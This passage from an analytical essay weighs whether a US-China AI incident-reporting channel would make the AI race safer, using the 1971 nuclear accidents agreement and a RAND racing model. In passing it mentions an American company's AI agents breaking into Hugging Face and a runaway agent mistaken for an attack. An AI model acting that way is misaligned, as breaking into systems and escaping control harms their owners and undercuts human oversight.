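On the optimistic view, the channel would still change the race. To have anything to report, Washington would probably need a national reporting rule for AI companies, which would be part of a minimum safety standard. Each government would also learn about dangers that it might otherwise dismiss as the other side's problem. Bessent, for example, claimed on CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, although an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Regular notices would make that claim harder to believe. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. There is a hopeful precedent, as the United States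 and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles eight months after their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

That precedent can also support the pessimistic view. The missile limits probably owed more to equal forces and good satellites than to the accident agreement. That agreement made the arms race safer but did not end it, and both countries went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

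A safer race could also be a faster one. In RAND's model of two countries, c is the harm from disasters that racing might bring. With the numbers used earlier and c at 20, a country holds back if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. If an incident channel prevented a fifth of the damage, c would fall to 16, and the country would need to be about 94% sure. If both countries raced, each would get a payoff of 54 instead of 50, so each would have less reason to hold back. The effect could reverse if the notices convinced both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, because that would raise their estimate of c.

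So far the agreements seem more likely to reduce accidents in the race than to make the competition healthy. Reducing accidents is still valuable, because a government that mistakes a runaway agent for an attack could retaliate against a country that never meant to harm it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could do more for healthy competition. If each government learned how the other tests models, and then required its own companies to pass comparable tests before release, developers in both countries would have less to gain by skipping tests. Neither government has publicly proposed such a requirement to the other.
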